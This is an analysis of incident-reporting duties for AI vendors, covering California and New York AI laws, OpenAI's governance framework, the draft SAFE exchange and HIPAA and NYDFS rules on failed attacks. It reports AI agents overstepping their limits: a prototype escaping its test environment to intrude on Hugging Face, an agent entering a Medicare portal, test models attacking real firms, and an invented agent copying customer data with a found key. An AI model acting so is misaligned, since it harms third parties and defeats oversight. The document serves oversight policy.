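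Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often has to investigate an incident to tell whether it involved deception or showed greater risk, and that the government cannot tell without a report. The laws therefore make the duty to report depend on facts that reports are supposed to reveal. Even if an incident were reportable, the state would learn little, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

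### A lower threshold, and the case for a high one

Arnold and Llerena would require reports on incidents that are likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. They would also extend the laws to models that companies use internally, because these can be more capable than the models on sale and run with fewer restrictions, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

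They want agencies to be able to adjust the list of reportable events and to investigate. The questions they would like answered include how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it alerted the affected parties. OpenAI has since answered several of these voluntarily, but a less open company might not have.

There are good reasons to keep the threshold high. If a state emergency office received a report on every event like those behind OpenAI's 100-plus notices, it could miss the few that needed urgent action. Reports also take up responders' time. A broad duty to report may also discourage companies from looking for incidents, as may a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of one.

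Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting has drawbacks and suggest ways to reduce them. A developer could send a simple notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a full account afterwards. Many events, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, could go into periodic reports with no urgent deadline. Companies could combine and anonymise some reports, and agencies could drop a type of event from the list once they understood it well. The law could also set minimum standards for risk assessments to stop companies from choosing not to look for problems.

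The volume argument seems strongest for California's 24-hour rule, because urgent alerts are useful only if they are rare. It is much weaker for a short summary due after 15 days. An office could sort a few dozen of those a month without much trouble, and a developer that had investigated an incident properly would already have written most of the text. The incentive not to look for incidents is the more serious problem, because a minimum standard for risk assessments does not make developers search old records as OpenAI did after July.

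### What customers hear

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state of California, and urgent reports must go to an authority that can act on them. The RAISE Act requires reports to New York's government. Neither law requires developers to notify the businesses that use their models. Arnold and Llerena discuss both laws and Illinois's SB 315, and they mention no such duty in any of the three. In the EU, Article 55 and the Code of Practice's incident commitment also require reports only to authorities.

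Article 20 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring customer notice. A provider that finds its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must correct the system and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This duty applies even if no incident has occurred, so in that respect it is broader than a duty to report incidents. But it does not cover companies that only supply the underlying model, and it will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

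The dates of OpenAI's incidents show that deadlines for reporting to an authority do little to help anyone else. The table assumes that the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both qualified under each set of rules, that New York's law was already in force, and that each deadline ran from when OpenAI knew of its agents' role. For the Medicare breach, the table counts from 12 August, by which date OpenAI's security team had documented the case.

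| | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days | 25 July | 17 August |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have met all three deadlines and still told Services Australia last, two weeks after telling California, because the laws set no deadline for telling the organisation whose portal the agent had entered. A deploying customer would be in the same position unless its contract promised notice.

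Customers can get some information by asking for it. Under the Code's transparency commitments, "downstream providers", meaning companies that build a vendor's model into their own AI systems, can request the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own duties under the AI Act. The vendor must answer, normally within 14 days. The hospital's supplier could use this to ask whether the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol invents missing data, as versions of the model did in training. The main limitation is that a customer has to know there is something to ask about. The vendor can also withhold trade secrets, and the hospital itself would usually have to rely on its supplier to ask.

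Arnold and Llerena recommend giving governments the power to share what they learn with the public and with vulnerable companies, for instance when one software flaw affects many businesses. These warnings would reach companies that have no contract with the vendor. They would be an indirect way to inform the vendor's own customers, because the vendor can already contact them, while the government would first have to read the report and decide whom to warn.

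### OpenAI's reporting procedure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI does most of this work under an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan and has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. It may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant internal teams. Some investigate the root cause, scope and impact while others contain the damage. OpenAI also assesses whether the law requires a report and, if so, uses the findings to write one.

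The response plan sensibly defines safety incidents more broadly than the law does, so staff can deal with a worrying event without first settling whether it meets a definition as complicated as California's. The framework commits the developer to meeting the legal deadlines but sets no time limits for rating an incident or deciding whether to report it. Five days could easily pass if staff waited to find the root cause before starting the legal analysis, so in urgent cases they would have to do both at once.

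The severity rating matters most, because an incident with a low rating may never reach the people who decide on reports. Similarly, in June, on-call staff let the hacking test continue after an alert. The framework does not describe who checks such decisions. In September, OpenAI announced a right to appeal to senior leadership over decisions about public disclosure, and a similar right for reports to authorities would be useful.

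The framework covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face intrusion would probably be covered because it escaped from its test environment. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU. The Irish company could therefore have to report the intrusion within five days even if the American one did not have to report it.

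The framework does not list business customers among its named recipients. But when OpenAI analyses its legal duties, it also considers whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", which could include telling customers. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a contract that requires OpenAI to notify it of particular events, such as stolen weights or a failed safeguard in a model it uses. OpenAI would already be investigating such an event, so the extra work would mainly be deciding which customers to tell and how much they need to know.

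## Deadlines in the draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

EU and state AI laws set no general deadline for vendors to tell business customers about an incident, but an industry proposal would. On 4 August 2026, a coalition called the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would warn any organisation affected by their AI agents, warn exposed customers within 72 hours, and send a confidential report to the exchange. The exchange would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them.

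Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, including large buyers of technology such as BlackRock, Capital One and Visa. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft and now runs the alliance.

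SAFE is still a proposal, so joining the Open Secure AI Alliance does not yet bind a company to any deadline. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as a current request for comments. When the software company GitLab joined in October, its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), did not mention SAFE.

### Reportable events

Members would report four main kinds of event:

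- an AI system enters or exploits an outside system without permission;
- an agent escapes a technical boundary, such as a test environment, and affects others;
- an AI system gains access to someone else's confidential data;
- an agent keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that this is out of scope.

The list would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, which the vendors' data processing addenda do not. It also covers all confidential data, so a customer's source code would count even if it contained no personal data. But SAFE would probably not apply to the original hospital example, where a human intruder rather than an AI system copied patient notes from the vendor's servers, so the customer would still need the addendum.

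The draft is less clear about deliberate misuse. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission, which fits a literal reading of the first event. But people had ordered the attacks, and the draft seems aimed mainly at agents that go beyond what their operators wanted. If it does cover deliberate misuse, a large vendor could have far more to report.

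The fourth event covers some unsuccessful attempts. An agent can probe a system for hours without getting in, and the draft makes this reportable if the operator suspected a problem and the agent carried on. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* adds that members would report certain near misses.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be the most valuable reports. Companies rarely publish them, and the usual system for reporting vulnerabilities doesn't suit them because a misbehaving agent often leaves no software flaw to patch. Sending these reports to an exchange seems better than sending them to every customer. A hospital can do little with the news that an agent somewhere tried to access a system and was blocked, but analysts who see thirty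 such reports may learn which safeguard is missing.

### Why intent does not matter

According to Axios, the draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member would have to report an incident even if it had believed the environment was simulated.

The rule fits a case that Anthropic had disclosed four days earlier. SiliconANGLE reports that three of Anthropic's models attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real cybersecurity company's systems. The company would have needed to check its logs and replace its keys whether or not Anthropic had meant to isolate the test.

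Ignoring intent also has a practical advantage. The operator holds most of the evidence about what it intended, so a rule based on intent would let it decide for itself whether it had to report, perhaps after weeks of investigation. California's law has a similar problem because one of its categories depends on whether a model used deception. Under SAFE, the operator can report before it explains what happened.

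The fourth event still depends on what the operator suspects. A company could avoid the resulting duty by training its staff not to write their suspicions down. A constructive knowledge standard could close this gap by also counting the event when a careful operator would have suspected something.

### The schedule

| Step | Latest time | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the affected organisation | As soon as possible | The incident affected it |
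| Notice to customers | 72 hours | Their exposure is credible |
| Confidential report to the exchange | Four business days | The event is reportable |
| Advisory to a wider group of customers | 14 days | When warranted |
| Preliminary public report | 30 days | When appropriate |
| Update on remediation | 90 days | None stated |

The order is sensible because the people who can limit the damage hear first. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, similarly says in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) that companies may often need to contact a product's users before the public.

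The wider 14-day advisory could help businesses like those that had built agents on GPT-5.6 Sol before the Hugging Face intrusion. The 72-hour notice might never reach them, because they had lost no data and so would not be "exposed" customers in the usual sense. But the advisory is issued "when warranted," which leaves the decision to send it largely to the vendor.

Publication within 30 days would be fast by current standards. IT Brew reports that the security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. But that figure includes the time before anyone noticed the agent, and the 30-day limit may not. Members could also take longer than 30 days, because the draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes the limit "subject to security, legal and investigative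 constraints."

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. Counting from that date, the draft schedule would have required a report to the exchange by 18 August and a public report by 11 September. OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September could hardly have counted as notice "as soon as possible".

SAFE would also notify affected parties itself after receiving a report, according to SiliconANGLE, so they could still have been warned if OpenAI's own message went to the wrong inbox.

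### What makes an exposure credible

The customer deadline depends on the word "credible", which could mean several things. Suppose an agent enters a folder of requests from forty customers, and the logs do not record which files it opened. If "credible" means "possible", the vendor must warn all forty. If it means "probable", the vendor might warn nobody until it works out what the agent was looking for.

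The most useful reading lies between the two. An exposure would be credible once specific evidence showed that an agent or intruder could have reached a customer's data, even if nobody could prove that it had opened or copied anything. That threshold is lower than the "reasonable degree of certainty" that EU regulators associate with awareness of a data breach. It is still higher than the suspicion that OpenAI's suppliers must report, because a strange alert with no link to a particular customer would not be enough.

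It is also unclear what a customer must be exposed to. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the phrase as "credible [data] exposure", with brackets showing that the outlet added "data". Without that word, the duty could cover a customer whose agents run on a model with a newly discovered tendency to delete files, who would have to wait for the 14-day advisory if only data exposure counted.

When the clock starts matters as much as how long members would have for each step, but Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe only the length. The 72 hours can hardly start before the exposure becomes credible, since members have no duty to customers until then. The other periods could start at occurrence, detection or a formal determination.

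### An invented incident, day by day

Suppose the vendor in the hospital example joins SAFE and uses an agent to tidy its stored records. The agent finds a key to a laboratory's server in one of the hospital supplier's old requests. The period for telling customers would start at credible exposure, and all the other periods would start at the first alert.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What is due |
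|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 am | The agent uses the key to enter the laboratory's server | Nothing, because nobody knows |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 am | An alert shows whose key the agent is using. An employee suspects a problem but lets the agent work for two more hours | Notice to the laboratory as soon as possible |
| Friday 5 March, 9 am | Investigators find that the agent copied requests from 39 other customers to the laboratory's server | Nothing yet |
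| Sunday 7 March, 9 am | 72 hours have passed since the alert | Notice to the supplier |
| Monday 8 March, 9 am | 72 hours have passed since investigators found the copied requests | Notice to the other 39 customers |
| Wednesday 10 March | Four business days have passed since the alert | Report to the exchange |
| Thursday 18 March | The vendor knows that the agent tends to use any key it finds | Advisory to customers with similar agents, if warranted |
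| Saturday 3 April | The investigation continues | Preliminary public report, if appropriate |
| Wednesday 2 June | The vendor has changed how it stores keys | Update on remediation |

Although the draft would let the vendor wait until Sunday, the vendor should phone the laboratory on Thursday morning, before it knows why the agent was there. It should call the supplier at the same time, because the supplier can cancel the key in minutes.

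Customers need separate deadlines because the vendor learns of their exposure at different times. If the vendor later finds a fortieth customer's requests on the server, it should have 72 hours from then to notify that customer, and it should not delay the other notices to send them all together.

Some contracts would require faster notice than SAFE. If the copied requests contained patient notes and the vendor used Anthropic's addendum, the 48-hour deadline for notifying those customers would probably fall on Sunday morning, a day before SAFE's. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as respecting existing contractual and legal duties, so the 48-hour deadline would still apply. SAFE would most benefit customers whose requests contained only code, business plans or keys.

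Starting the clock at a different event would change nearly every date. If the periods ran from the break-in itself, the supplier's 72 hours would expire at the alert. If they ran from a formal decision on Friday 12 March that the event was reportable, notice to the 39 customers would not be due until 15 March, to the exchange until 18 March and to the public until 11 April. The vendor could claim to have met the schedule under either reading, so the final text needs to specify when the clock starts for each step.

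The hospital is not in the table. It would still depend on the supplier for a warning, unless the vendor treated it as an affected organisation because the copied requests included its patients' notes.

### Records that could end up in court

After a reportable event, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and records of human approval, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026). Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios this was like a flight recorder. The recorder in this comparison is the agent's harness, the software around the model that lets it act and can log what it does.

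The customer that deploys a model often runs the harness. The draft invites such businesses to take part, so the hospital's supplier could join and would then have to keep these records and report break-ins by its own agent. Without the supplier's help, the vendor could report little more than the calls to its model.

TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* makes the main legal objection to this arrangement. It quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the preserved records. The drafters cite NASA's confidential aviation reporting system as their model, but that system offers pilots limited immunity, while SAFE offers companies none. A cautious legal department might therefore advise a company to stay out of SAFE or to write as little as possible.

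The drafters reply that security companies already share threat information without special protection. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That is encouraging, but it comes from the scheme's first days, before anyone had been asked for a damaging report. Companies usually share information about attacks by others, but under SAFE they would be describing harm done by their own agents.

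US law might protect part of a report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share data about threats and vulnerabilities with the government and each other, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A description of how an agent broke in might qualify, but an account of why the employee let it continue for two hours probably would not. Protection for sharing information also would not excuse the break-in itself. And the protection may not last. The law lapsed twice within a year, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) gives 11 December 2026 as its current expiry date. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend it through 2035.

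In a comment on *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay on SAFE, Justin Philip Flores argued that full immunity would be hard to justify politically after a summer of escaped agents. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without anyone reporting it, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to reveal. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official who wrote the essay, conceded the point but replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record.

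The objection is weaker for customer notices than for reports to the exchange. A notice can be short, and the business receiving it would have a claim against the vendor even without the notice. The draft could also include the provision in Anthropic's addendum that a notice is not an admission of fault.

### No enforcement, and the largest vendors outside

The Linux Foundation says the lack of enforcement is deliberate, because it wants SAFE to focus on learning instead of blame. But a member could miss every deadline without anyone outside noticing. At a conference in Prague in October, someone asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the alliance was only a symbolic gesture. He answered that its success depends on the participants and pointed to how many there are, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). He also accepted that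 companies will ask whether sharing is good for business. A long list of members is weak evidence that they will share, since a company risks little by joining until its first embarrassing incident.

A customer can make up for some of SAFE's missing enforcement by copying the 72-hour duty into its contract with the vendor. Late notice would then be a breach of contract, and the customer could itself define "credible exposure" and when the 72 hours begin.

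Another concern is who would control the exchange. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings, and the draft would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". TinyFish objects that reports would go to the alliance and not to an independent third party. Members could be sending accounts of their worst failures to a body that their competitors helped to set up. Accascina worries more about publication, and would keep reports confidential but make the lessons public by default. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication was safe. That approach would serve customers better, because many will never join the alliance and would otherwise not learn which safeguards keep failing.

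For customers of the leading AI companies, the most serious weakness is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. Tech.eu reported in October that all three still had not joined, and neither had Meta. Asked about OpenAI, Weatherford said that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of others. He did not say whether OpenAI was among them.

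The alliance's support for open models may put off companies that mainly sell closed ones. Red Hat, one of the drafters, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were critical to resolving the threat from proprietary ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the alliance grew out of an open letter supporting open-source AI that OpenAI and Google both signed.

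OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026), a Bengali-language article based on reporting by The Information. The body could start work by early 2027 and would turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards. The plans Prothom Alo describes concern safety standards and the testing of models before release, though a deadline for telling customers about incidents would also suit the body's purpose well.

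Some customers of these companies might benefit from SAFE indirectly. Microsoft and Amazon take part in the alliance, and both sell other developers' models through their cloud platforms. If they adopted the schedule, they would have to warn exposed customers about reportable events that they knew of. To warn customers about incidents that a developer would otherwise keep to itself, they would first need a similar promise from that developer.

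## Reporting failed attacks in health care and New York finance

SAFE would cover some unsuccessful attempts by AI agents, but vendors also constantly face failed attacks by people and their automated tools. Two older sets of US rules cover these. Health contractors must report attempted break-ins to the organisations they serve, and may do so in bulk. New York's financial regulator expects firms to judge which failed attacks are serious enough to report. Cloud contracts often leave failed attempts out of the definition of an incident, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's data processing addenda do in effect.

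### When a wrong password is an incident

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of health records, covers electronic patient information. According to HHS, the US health department, the rule defines a security incident as the "attempted or successful" unauthorised access, use, disclosure, alteration or destruction of information, or interference with a system's operations. A stranger's guess at a password is therefore an incident. Strictly speaking, a ping is too, though it is only a short message that checks whether a computer exists at a particular internet address.

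Under the Security Rule, a hospital's contractors must report their security incidents to the hospital, though the hospital generally does not have to report its own to outsiders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizational requirements* (2020) requires any contract with a "business associate", HIPAA's name for a contractor that handles patient information, to oblige the contractor to report "any security incident of which it becomes aware". The contractor's own contracts with subcontractors must include the same term.

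This is a duty to notify customers, which AI laws mostly lack. HHS's *If a CSP experiences a security incident* confirms that it applies to cloud providers that hold patient information, even when their customer is itself a contractor. An AI vendor that stores patient notes for a US hospital's software supplier is in much the same position. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard addendum meets this requirement, so the supplier would need a separate HIPAA agreement.

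Contractors dislike the rule because it could require so many notices. A vendor that blocked 5,000 hostile logins a day would record 150,000 incidents in a month, and telling 2,000 health customers about each one would take 300 million notices.

HIPAA Blog's *Must a BAA require the Business Associate to report unsuccessful Security Incidents?* (2015) accepts that reporting every ping is an impossible burden, but concludes that a business associate agreement (BAA) must still cover failed attempts because the definition of a security incident includes them. Three years later, a lawyer wrote to the blog about contracts that limit the reporting of incidents short of a breach, especially pings. By then, Drummond (2018), the health lawyer who runs the blog, had settled on including pings in the contract but keeping the reporting to "the barest minimum" that still complies.

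### Standing notices and monthly totals

A standing notice is one way to reach that minimum. The contractor tells the customer in advance that certain kinds of failed attacks happen constantly, and the customer accepts this as the report of all future failed attacks of those kinds. The contractor still reports each successful attempt separately.

For example, the software company Zywave tells customers in a public notice, *HIPAA Security*, that its networks experience "numerous denial of service attacks, port scans, and pings each month" and that these attempts are unsuccessful. (A denial-of-service attack floods a system with traffic, and a port scan is an automated search for open connections into a computer.) Zywave says the notice is intended to fulfil its duty to provide a security incident report.

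That is efficient but has weaknesses. Zywave's notice is a web page, whereas a clause in a signed contract would show that the customer had agreed to the arrangement. Including denial-of-service attacks is also risky, because an attack that slows a service for an hour has interfered with its operations even if nobody got in. A careful clause would cover only denial-of-service attacks that customers never noticed.

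It is also doubtful whether a notice can "report" an attack that has not happened yet. The standing notice has some support, because HHS leaves the level of detail, frequency and format of reports to the contract and allows incidents with different risks to be treated differently. But HHS's examples involve a little more reporting than a standing notice provides. *Under the Security Rule must plan sponsors report security incidents* is about employers and others that sponsor health plans, though HHS considers it relevant to contractors too. It suggests that a sponsor could report only the total number of pings each month, but that a suspicious pattern of pings or a specific malicious incident might require a detailed report as soon as the sponsor becomes aware of it.

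The guidance sensibly distinguishes routine events from patterns, though it is not binding law. A monthly total takes the vendor very little effort to produce, and it lets the customer see when one month differs from the last, which a standing notice cannot do.

A total for the whole vendor, however, can hide a rise in attacks on one customer. If failed logins on a supplier's accounts rose from 200 a month to 9,000, the supplier would want to know, but the extra 8,800 would add only about 6% to the vendor's usual monthly total of 150,000. A useful summary would therefore count attempts on each customer's accounts separately, group them by type and show the previous month's numbers.

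Even a good summary is too slow to serve as a warning, so summaries suit events that need no response. If the vendor sends its March figures on 5 April, the customer learns of a 1 March attack 35 days after it happened.

The contractor's duty covers only incidents it becomes aware of, and a vendor that blocks each login attempt separately may never notice that 9,000 of them came from one group. HHS says the contract can settle whether identifying patterns of attempts is reasonable and appropriate. A customer that wants to hear about campaigns should use the contract to require the vendor to look for them.

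Besides reporting incidents, the contractor must document them and their outcomes, and HIPAA requires it to keep those records for six years. For a ping, however, HHS accepts a brief record such as aggregate statistics, so a customer that begins to suspect an intrusion long afterwards may find only a number, with no addresses or times. A customer that wants more detail should require it in the contract.

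### Sixty days for a breach

A separate HIPAA rule covers successful thefts of patient information. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor to notify its customer of a breach "without unreasonable delay" and within 60 calendar days of discovering it. The notice must identify, as far as possible, each person whose information was involved. The contract can shorten this deadline but not extend it.

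Sixty days is 30 times the 48-hour limit in Anthropic's addendum. If the AI company, the cloud platform and the software supplier each took the full 60 days, the hospital at the end of the chain would hear after 180 days, compared with six days if each had promised notice within 48 hours. Such a wait should be unlawful in most cases because companies must avoid unreasonable delay, and the periods can overlap if one company acts as another's agent, but a US hospital still should not rely on the legal maximum.

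Together, the two rules can also produce an odd result. Under HHS's example, a contractor might report a suspicious but unsuccessful attack as soon as it knew of it, while a contractor that had lost patient records could take weeks to report the loss. The flexible rule for incidents leads to faster notice when the parties use it well, and the fixed limit for breaches is too long to speed up reporting much.

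HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes a shorter deadline, as part of the first changes to the Security Rule since 2013. The proposal has been pending for almost two years. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a contractor would have to notify its customer within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan, its plan for keeping systems running or restoring them in an emergency. Subcontractors would have to notify the contractors above them in the same way.

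It is better to start the clock when a company activates its emergency plan than when it formally decides that an incident is reportable. A company can put off that decision, but it can hardly put off its emergency plan while its systems are down. The proposal would suit outages and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays). It would do little for other incidents, such as an intruder quietly copying patient notes or an attack that fails, because these probably wouldn't cause anyone to activate the plan.

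HHS has not adopted the proposal. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* reports that the government's 2026 regulatory agenda lists it as a "long-term action", with a projected date more than a year later than in the previous agenda. HHS finalised a different set of HIPAA changes in November 2026. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* says these amend the Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule. But they will require many health organisations to revise their contracts with contractors by January 2028. A hospital could ask for 24-hour notice when it renegotiates those contracts, without waiting for HHS.

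### New York's test of seriousness

New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, has applied since 2017 to banks, insurers and other financial companies that the state licenses. It defines a "cybersecurity event" as broadly as HIPAA defines an incident. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) keeps the original wording, which covers any act or attempt, "successful or unsuccessful", to gain unauthorised access to an information system or to disrupt or misuse it.

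The regulation, by contrast, has never required a firm to report every event, and reports go to the Department, not to customers. Originally, a firm had to report an event within 72 hours of determining either that another government body required notice of it or that the event had "a reasonable likelihood of materially harming" a material part of the firm's normal operations.

In 2017 guidance, the Department took the view that firms should report some failed attacks. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the duty covers an attack that "has or had" a reasonable likelihood of causing material harm. A firm therefore has to consider how dangerous the attack was before it failed, even though the defences have worked by the time anyone assesses it. The Department expected that most unsuccessful attacks, especially routine ones, would not qualify, and wanted to hear about those "sufficiently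 serious to raise a concern".

Firms were to judge this partly from their own understanding of the risks they face. According to Inside Privacy's *New York DFS Publishes FAQs on New Cybersecurity Regulations*, they should also consider what measures and resources they used in response, and whether any were exceptional. For example, if senior staff worked through the weekend to stop an intruder, the attack was probably significant even though it failed.

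Effort is a practical measure because the firm knows what it did, but it can misrepresent how serious an attack was. A bank with excellent automatic defences might stop a dangerous attack without any action by staff, while a badly prepared bank might call an emergency meeting over a port scan. The better-defended bank would report less, although its account of how the attack worked might be more useful to others.

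The Department also said that it trusts firms to exercise appropriate judgement about failed attacks and does not intend to penalise "honest, good faith judgment", as quoted by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. A vendor that had to make similar judgements for its customers would want the same protection. In a contract, though, such a promise would make it hard to challenge a vendor that consistently judged attacks to be unimportant, because the vendor would hold nearly all the evidence and the customer would lack a regulator's power to demand records.

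### What changed in 2023

The amendment added the narrower term "cybersecurity incident". According to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS finalizes cybersecurity rule amendments* (2023), the Department kept "event" in several parts of the regulation but used "incident" in the notification requirement.

| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm must report | Events that another government body must hear about, or that are reasonably likely to cause material harm | Incidents that meet either of those tests, or that put ransomware on a material part of the firm's systems |
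| Where it happened | Not specified | At the firm, an affiliate or a third-party service provider |
| Deadline | 72 hours from a determination | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| Later information | No stated duty to update | A continuing duty to report material changes and new information |
| Payments to extortionists | No separate duty | Notice within 24 hours of payment and a written explanation within 30 days |

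A failed attack can still be an incident, because the new term means an event that has occurred and meets one of the tests, and an event still includes an unsuccessful attempt. The test of likely harm has hardly changed, so the 2017 guidance remains a reasonable way to apply it. The ransomware test, however, depends on the attack's result. If a bank's software stops the ransomware before it runs, that test does not apply, and the bank has to assess how much harm the attack could have done.

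The duty to report extortion payments refers to events rather than incidents, and even an unsuccessful attempt is an event. A bank that paid a blackmailer who falsely claimed to have broken into its systems would apparently still have to report the payment within 24 hours.

Firms must also report internally on some attacks that they do not report to the Department. The head of information security must report to the board at least once a year on material cybersecurity events, which can include failed ones, and must report significant events in good time. This resembles HHS's guidance, which separates periodic summaries from prompt individual reports, except that here the reports stay inside the company.

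### What a bank needs from its AI vendor

The amended regulation affects AI vendors mainly through the term "third-party service provider", which covers a vendor that provides services to a bank and has access to the bank's nonpublic information. A vendor usually has that access if bank employees put such information into prompts. The bank could have to report an intrusion at such a vendor.

The bank can't report an event at a vendor until it learns of it. The regulation requires the bank to have guidelines on vendors that cover, where applicable, notice of any cybersecurity event "directly impacting" the bank's systems or the nonpublic information that the vendor holds. It sets no deadline for that notice, and the bank may address notice through its checks on the vendor instead of a contract term. If a vendor took 48 hours to notify the bank and the bank needed a day to determine that the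 event was an incident, the report to the Department would be due six days after the vendor became aware of the event.

The words "directly impacting" exclude nearly all failed attacks, even though "event" suggests that banks should ask about them. A blocked attack rarely affects the bank's systems or information. The guideline also covers more than personal data. Nonpublic information includes business information whose disclosure would cause the bank a material adverse impact, so a draft merger agreement in a prompt would probably count. A bank that accepted OpenAI's or Anthropic's addendum unchanged would therefore have a gap in its own guidelines on vendors, because those addenda provide for notice only for personal data.

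### Leaving failed attacks out

A cloud contract can exclude failed attacks by stating that failed logins, pings and port scans are not security incidents, or by defining an incident in terms of its result. OpenAI's and Anthropic's addenda use the second method.

If a contract excludes failed attacks from reporting, customers don't receive notices they cannot use, and the vendor doesn't have to judge seriousness or count pings. EU data protection law permits this because a processor has to report only breaches. A contract involving US patient information cannot exclude failed attacks, because HIPAA requires it to cover attempts.

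The exclusion's main defect is that the vendor alone decides whether an attack was unsuccessful. After the attack through the Axios software library in March 2026, OpenAI concluded that the intruders had probably not copied its signing certificate, which left open the possibility that they had. A vendor that classifies such a case as a failed attempt has decided that it owes nobody a notice, based on evidence that no customer can see. A fairer exclusion would apply only when the vendor has positive evidence of failure, such as a log showing that a firewall rejected the connection. If the logs are missing or the intruder could have altered them, the vendor should treat the attack as a possible success.

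OpenAI does not accept the exclusion from its own suppliers, who must report even suspected incidents.

### Four attacks that failed

The table shows how each approach would govern a vendor's notices to customers in particular cases, although New York's test was written for reports to a regulator. The standing-notice column assumes the contract follows HHS's examples, with a monthly total for routine attempts and a prompt report for patterns and serious attacks.

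| Failed attack | Standing notice | Judgement of seriousness | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked login | No individual notice; counted in the monthly total | Not reported | Not reported |
| Failed jailbreak | Counted in the monthly total if it sought protected data; otherwise probably not an incident | Not reported unless exceptional | Not reported |
| Repeated campaign against one customer | Individual, detailed report as soon as the vendor sees the pattern | Individual notice within 72 hours, if the vendor judges it serious | Not reported |
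| Nearly successful theft of model weights | Individual report as soon as the vendor is aware, if the contract covers the systems that hold the weights | Individual notice within 72 hours of the vendor's determination | Not reported |

Under all three approaches, an ordinary blocked login rightly gets no message of its own. But if someone enters the correct password and is stopped only by a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, the password is no longer secret, and the account's owner should be told within minutes. An automatic email is enough.

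A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards. If someone asks for a nerve agent recipe and the model refuses, no patient information is put at risk, so the attempt is probably not a HIPAA incident. New York's definition is wider because it includes attempts to "misuse" a system, but a single refused request doesn't harm anyone's operations. For most customers, a monthly count of attempts on their own account would be enough.

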